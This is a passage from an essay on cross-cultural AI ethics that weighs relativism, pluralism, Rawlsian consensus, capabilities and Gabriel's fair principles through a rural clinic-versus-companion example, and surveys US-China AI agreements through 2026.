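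For surveillance, elder care and protective rules about AI companions, we can't separate the causes with existing evidence. Chinese citizens may accept cameras because they value order, because they trust the government, because they have seen crime fall, or because objecting is risky. These causes also strengthen each other, since a state that runs the schools and controls the press can teach people to want what it already does. Anonymous surveys would help, especially if Chinese emigrants and people in Taiwan and Singapore answered the same questions, though the emigrants may have left because they disagreed with the government.

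## Does disagreement about flourishing rule out shared aims for AI?

Whatever causes the differences between the United States and China, the two countries could still want some of the same things from AI. Americans and Chinese people can disagree about what makes a life go well and still want fewer deaths from cancer. It is harder to say what else they could agree on and whether an agreement would last.

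### Disagreement, relativism and pluralism

Surveys support the *descriptive* claim that people disagree about the good life, but this doesn't mean that nobody is right about it. *Relativism* is the further claim that no standard is correct across cultures, so a life can be good only by the standard of some culture. *Pluralism* is the view that there are several good ways to live, within limits. A pluralist can think that a monk and a mother of five both live well, but that a prisoner in permanent solitary confinement does not.

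Disagreement alone doesn't establish relativism. Smoking caused lung cancer even when doctors disagreed about whether it did. A relativist can reply that doctors could settle the matter by following smokers for years, while nobody has a similar test for whether divorce is wrong. The philosopher J. L. Mackie made a related argument in 1977. He thought people approve of monogamy because they live in a monogamous society, not because they discovered it is right.

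Mackie's argument is better than a bare appeal to disagreement, but it doesn't lead to relativism either. He concluded that no moral claim is objectively true, which would include the claim that each culture should follow its own standard. Some apparent disagreements about values are partly about facts, such as whether AI companions weaken friendships.

Relativism also supports tolerance less than people expect. In 1972, the philosopher Bernard Williams pointed out that "no society should condemn another" is itself a rule for all societies. *Toward a Cultural Co-Genesis of AI Ethics* (2025) adds the practical worry that cultures can't collaborate without giving up core values if there is no shared standard for comparing their ethics.

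A proposal for common ground should also help with real decisions. Suppose a government can pay for only one of two AI programmes in a rural district. One gives clinics a tool that detects cancer earlier, and the other gives isolated pensioners AI companions.

### Rawls's overlapping consensus

Rawls hoped that people with different religions and philosophies could accept the same political principles, each for their own reasons. He called this an *overlapping consensus* and contrasted it with a *modus vivendi*, a truce that each side keeps only while it can't win. Catholics and Protestants sometimes tolerated each other this way in the sixteenth century, and either would have imposed its faith if it had become strong enough. An overlapping consensus should survive a shift in power because each side thinks the principles are right.

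In the rural district, nearly everyone has a reason to support the clinics. Thayer favours AI for diagnosing cancer, a follower of Mencius would want parents to live longer, and the Communist Party could call the programme common prosperity. AI companions are more divisive. A liberal would let the pensioners choose, while VanderWeele and Teubner want companies to stop making most AI companions. Overlapping support therefore favours the clinics, but the programme with the fewest opponents may not do the most good. Rawls also meant overlapping consensus for basic matters such as liberties, not for every budget.

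He also limited the consensus to "reasonable" views, whose holders will accept fair terms with people who disagree with them. A government that jails its critics would probably fail this test, so the consensus might exclude one of the two parties that most need to agree. In *The Law of Peoples* (1999), however, Rawls thought that liberal societies should tolerate "decent" non-liberal societies if they respect a short list of human rights and consult their people. China's critics and defenders disagree about whether it qualifies today.

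### Nussbaum's list and Sen's doubts

The philosopher Martha Nussbaum starts from *capabilities*, people's real opportunities to do and be things. Sen, who developed the idea first, points out that someone who is fasting may eat as little as someone who is starving, but only the person fasting could have eaten more.

Nussbaum lists ten central capabilities, including bodily health, play, affiliation, and control over one's political and material surroundings. She thinks a government should bring everyone up to a minimum level of each. Her approach fits pluralism because people can choose not to use a capability, as a monk does when he decides not to marry. But her list includes free speech and political participation, so the Chinese Communist Party could accept only part of it.

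Sen has no objection to lists of capabilities made for a particular purpose. In a 2004 article, he objected to theorists fixing one list for every society without public discussion, because people may change their minds about what matters after hearing each other. His approach is no easier for the Chinese government to accept, since it requires free public debate.

If the government used Nussbaum's list, it would need to find out how many people in the district fall below the minimum for health, how many fall below it for affiliation, and whether the companions help pensioners have relationships or only fill their evenings. Each capability matters separately, so a large gain in one does not make up for a shortfall in another. If both groups are below the minimum, the government owes something to both, but the list does not rank their claims. Sen would have the farmers and the pensioners debate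 whom to help first. That would at least produce a decision, though the most isolated pensioners are the least likely to attend.

### Gabriel's search for fair principles

*Artificial Intelligence, Values and Alignment* (Gabriel, 2020) applies Rawls's ideas to AI. Iason Gabriel, a philosopher at DeepMind, doubts that any existing moral theory captures the whole truth. He argues that even if someone found the true theory, reason and evidence probably wouldn't persuade everyone else. Building powerful AI on one doctrine would therefore impose it on people who reject it, which could become a form of domination. He concludes that people should look for principles widely accepted as fair rather than for the one true morality.

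This approach is more modest than looking for the truth, but it isn't neutral. Gabriel says such approaches start from the conviction that people are free and equal. Someone who thinks officials or priests should decide how others live has no reason to accept that.

Gabriel considers three ways to find fair principles. One is to build on human rights, which have defenders in African, Islamic, Western and Confucian traditions. Rights against violence have wide support but leave many choices open. For example, they permit both programmes in the rural district. A right to health care would favour the clinics, but such rights have less support worldwide.

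Existing codes of AI ethics have a similar problem. Gabriel cites a 2019 review of 84 codes, which found that they converged on transparency, fairness, avoiding harm, responsibility and privacy, but differed on what these words mean. Most of the codes came from richer countries. Participants in *Lost in Translation* (2026) likewise said that common frameworks rest on particular cultures' assumptions about harm and fairness.

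Gabriel's second method is Rawls's *veil of ignorance*, behind which people choose principles without knowing their own beliefs or position in society. Gabriel thinks they would want AI to be safe and, more tentatively, to be under human control and benefit the worst-off. In the rural district, their choice between the cancer tool and the companions would depend on how they deal with risk. Suppose the cancer tool would give 20 patients ten more years of life each, or 200 years in total. The companions would improve the lives of 5,000 pensioners, and each pensioner considers the improvement worth 0.05 years of life (about 18 days), or 250 years in total. The economist John Harsanyi argued that someone with an equal chance of being anybody would choose the highest average welfare, which favours the companions. Rawls would protect the worst-off, who are probably the patients.

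The third method is to vote. With two programmes, a majority can decide. But suppose the government adds flood warnings as a third option, and three equal groups rank the programmes as follows:

| | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Farmers | Clinics | Companions | Flood warnings |
| Pensioners | Companions | Flood warnings | Clinics |
| Riverside families | Flood warnings | Clinics | Companions |

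Two out of three groups prefer clinics to companions, two prefer companions to flood warnings, and two prefer flood warnings to clinics. Whichever programme wins, a majority would have preferred another, so an official who sets the order of the votes can determine the result. Gabriel accepts that no voting system is perfect but thinks a vote can still make a decision legitimate.

Someone also has to decide whose views count. In *Relative Principals, Pluralistic Alignment, and the Structural Value Alignment Problem*, LaCroix (2026) argues that asking for whom a system is aligned, and what is sacrificed to align it, is more useful than asking which values are correct. The companions could be aligned for the pensioners, their children, the company or the ministry. LaCroix thinks institutions have to keep managing conflicts between such groups because no design can settle them permanently.

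### Agreeing on practice without agreeing on reasons

Two governments can follow the same rule without agreeing on why it is right. *Overcoming Barriers to Cross-cultural Cooperation in AI Ethics and Governance* (ÓhÉigeartaigh, Whittlestone and colleagues, 2020) argues that this makes cooperation between East and West easier than it looks. It draws on legal scholar Cass Sunstein's idea of an *incompletely theorised agreement*, in which people agree on a case without agreeing on the principle behind it. It also cites philosopher Charles Taylor's observation that Buddhists and Western philosophers disagree about humanity's place in the cosmos but can support the same human rights.

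ÓhÉigeartaigh and colleagues also blame misunderstandings for much of the mistrust. China's social credit system was a patchwork of separate schemes, some aimed at fraud and corruption, but many Westerners believed it gave every citizen a single score. Americans who think Chinese officials don't care about privacy may not know that the police ministry banned 100 apps in November 2019 for breaking data rules. Better information can correct such mistakes, but people can understand each other and still disagree. Learning more about Xinjiang, the region where most Uyghurs live, has not brought the American and Chinese governments closer together.

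The paper says the treaty banning nuclear weapons would have been impossible without practical agreement among people with different ethics. This is a weak example because no country with nuclear weapons has joined the treaty. Protecting the ozone layer, which the paper also mentions, is a better precedent because both the United States and China take part.

The philosopher Pak-Hang Wong objected in 2009 that norms without a shared justification may be too "thin", with no moral content. ÓhÉigeartaigh and colleagues reply that a norm with several independent justifications is sturdier than one with a single justification. That seems right as long as each side really accepts its justification. But people who share a rule can still disagree about how it applies to new cases. Suppose a liberal and a Confucian agree that AI companions must not make people dependent, the liberal because dependence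 undermines autonomy and the Confucian because it weakens families. If a companion keeps urging a widower to ring a daughter he doesn't want to talk to, the Confucian may approve and the liberal may call it meddling.

Agreement on practice could improve either programme the government is considering for its rural district, because American and Chinese engineers can agree on how to test a cancer detector without agreeing on why long lives matter. It would not settle which programme the government should buy.

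### When culture becomes an excuse

Wong warns in *Cultural Differences as Excuses?* that people can defend harmful AI by appealing to local culture. Many critics answer that human rights apply everywhere. Wong thinks advocates of governing AI through human rights have neglected cultural differences. If they only repeat that the rights are universal, they don't answer the appeal to culture.

One way to tell whether an appeal to local values is an excuse is to check whether the people who bear the burden had a chance to object. A village that asks for cameras after a series of burglaries can reasonably claim to be following its own values, but police who install cameras in a Uyghur neighbourhood can't make that claim on the residents' behalf. The same check applies to an American company that collects children's data and says that its customers value convenience. A ministry that wants to skip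 patients' consent in a rural district because "people here don't mind" could ask the patients whether they do.

Gabriel similarly thinks AI may need built-in constraints against oppressive practices, even those that a society widely supports. This goes further than checking who had a chance to object, because it would protect a minority even if it lost a vote after a free debate.

### Differences that compromise can't settle

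Some disagreements have no acceptable compromise. If a model tells a user in Chengdu what happened in Tiananmen Square, it breaks the Party's rules. Refusing to answer fails the standard of free speech, and a partial answer would satisfy neither side. Each country can apply its own rule at home, but people abroad who download a Chinese model may get its restrictions too.

Leaving surveillance of minorities to each country is worse, because it leaves the people who need protection without it. The Washington Post reported in 2020 that Huawei had tested face-recognition software that could alert the police when it spotted a Uyghur. Huawei said it was only a test. In 2022, the UN's human rights office found that China's detention of Uyghurs and other Muslims might amount to crimes against humanity, which Beijing denies. Countries could not resolve this disagreement by compromising on how many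 Uyghurs to monitor.

American police have misused the technology too. In 2020, Detroit police wrongly arrested Robert Williams, a black man, after software matched his photograph to footage of a shoplifter. Williams sued, and in 2024 the city agreed to restrict how its police use face recognition. A Uyghur in Xinjiang has no realistic way to win a case like that, so the two countries differ both in what the state does and in who can challenge it.

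ÓhÉigeartaigh and colleagues accept that deep disagreements about individuals and the state will remain. People who refuse to compromise on political speech or the treatment of minorities could still support cooperation on cancer detection. But they have reason to be wary of a shared aim like "AI for public safety", because cameras that can find a lost child can also follow a dissident.

### Does it matter in the long run?

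Some effective altruists, people who try to work out how to do the most good, expect that whichever country leads in AI could shape human life for a very long time. In one argument for preferring American leadership, members of this group concede that most people might live fairly well if the Communist Party's power were completely secure. The Party might then relax its censorship, and very capable AI might run a planned economy without disasters like the famine of the Great Leap Forward.

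The argument is that such a future would still miss most of the value it could have had. The best futures may depend on moral ideas nobody has thought of yet, and liberal societies seem more likely to find them because they let people argue for strange opinions. On this reasoning, the persecution of minorities today matters much less, because trillions of people may live in the future. Someone who thinks rights should not be traded against other people's welfare would reject the argument at that step.

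Others in the debate consider both futures very risky. They point out that cruel ideas, such as the belief that some people deserve eternal punishment, are common in the West too, and that Western institutions may not survive advanced AI.

All this is speculative, since nobody knows whether a lead in AI would last or whether a secure dictatorship would relax its control. The argument about undiscovered moral ideas also counts against American dominance if the United States would build its current values into everything. Gabriel warns against tying AI too closely to present-day morality, because earlier generations accepted serious injustices without recognizing them.

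### What the two governments have agreed

The United States and China have already accepted several of the same statements about AI, nearly all of them non-binding.

| Date | Commitment | United States | China |
|---|---|---|---|
| June 2019 | G20 principles for "human-centred" AI | Accepted | Accepted |
| November 2021 | UNESCO recommendation on AI ethics | Not a member at the time | Accepted |
| November 2023 | Bletchley Declaration on the risks of advanced AI | Signed | Signed |
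| March 2024 | UN resolution on safe and trustworthy AI | Proposed | Supported |
| July 2024 | UN resolution on helping poorer countries build AI capacity | Supported | Proposed |
| November 2024 | Human control over decisions to use nuclear weapons | Agreed | Agreed |
| February 2025 | Paris statement on inclusive and sustainable AI | Declined | Signed |
| September 2026 | Dialogue on AI and a channel for reporting incidents | Agreed | Agreed |

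The UNESCO recommendation illustrates Wong's worry about thin norms. It says nobody should use AI for mass surveillance, and China accepted it while running one of the world's largest camera networks.

In July 2025, three days after the White House published its AI Action Plan, China proposed a Global AI Governance Action Plan. It calls for international cooperation on safety testing, help for developing countries and a leading role for the UN. It also makes respect for national sovereignty a principle, which would let each government decide what models may say about it. Asia Times (2026) reports that China formed AI partnerships with 28 countries, mostly in the Global South, at a conference in Shanghai in July 2026.

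Trump and Xi met at the White House on 24 September 2026. *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that the White House said they had agreed to call AI "super intelligence", Trump's preferred term. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both governments' statements. They describe the same dialogue and the same channel for incidents, but the Chinese statement uses "AI" throughout. The two governments could evidently agree on a channel without agreeing on what to call the technology.

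CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) reports that the summit produced no major breakthroughs, though analysts thought the new working groups could help keep disputes from escalating. Scott Bessent, the US treasury secretary, said in November that the two sides also expected to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release. But according to *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026), Trump had said in September that he was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve America's lead.

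Trump and Xi met again on 19 November, in Shenzhen. BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) reports that they agreed on minimum guardrails, and that Washington had tightened its limits on exports of advanced AI chips just beforehand. EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026) reports that Trump opposed global regulation, while Xi called for the two countries to coordinate on safety. The next day, Bessent said both leaders wanted humans always involved in military decisions that use AI, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). "Involved" could mean that an officer checks every target, or that he approves a list of 500 at once.

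Rawls would probably call these arrangements a modus vivendi, since each government is still trying to get ahead of the other. *Beyond the AI 'race' metaphor* (Paraná, 2026), a column in *Beijing Review*, argues that talk of a race can be self-fulfilling. If each side thinks any restraint will let the other move ahead, both speed up, even if neither wanted to. A channel for communicating about incidents can help with this without any agreement about the good life. The United States and the Soviet Union set up their hotline in 1963, after the Cuban missile crisis, because both feared an accidental war.

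Even so, the dispute over political speech could arise in the channel. Berkowitz notes that it isn't clear which incidents would qualify. If AI agents from a Chinese company broke into an American hospital's computers, both governments would presumably want to talk within the hour. But if an American model helped people in China spread documents that embarrassed the Party, Beijing might report an incident, and Washington might reply that nothing had gone wrong.
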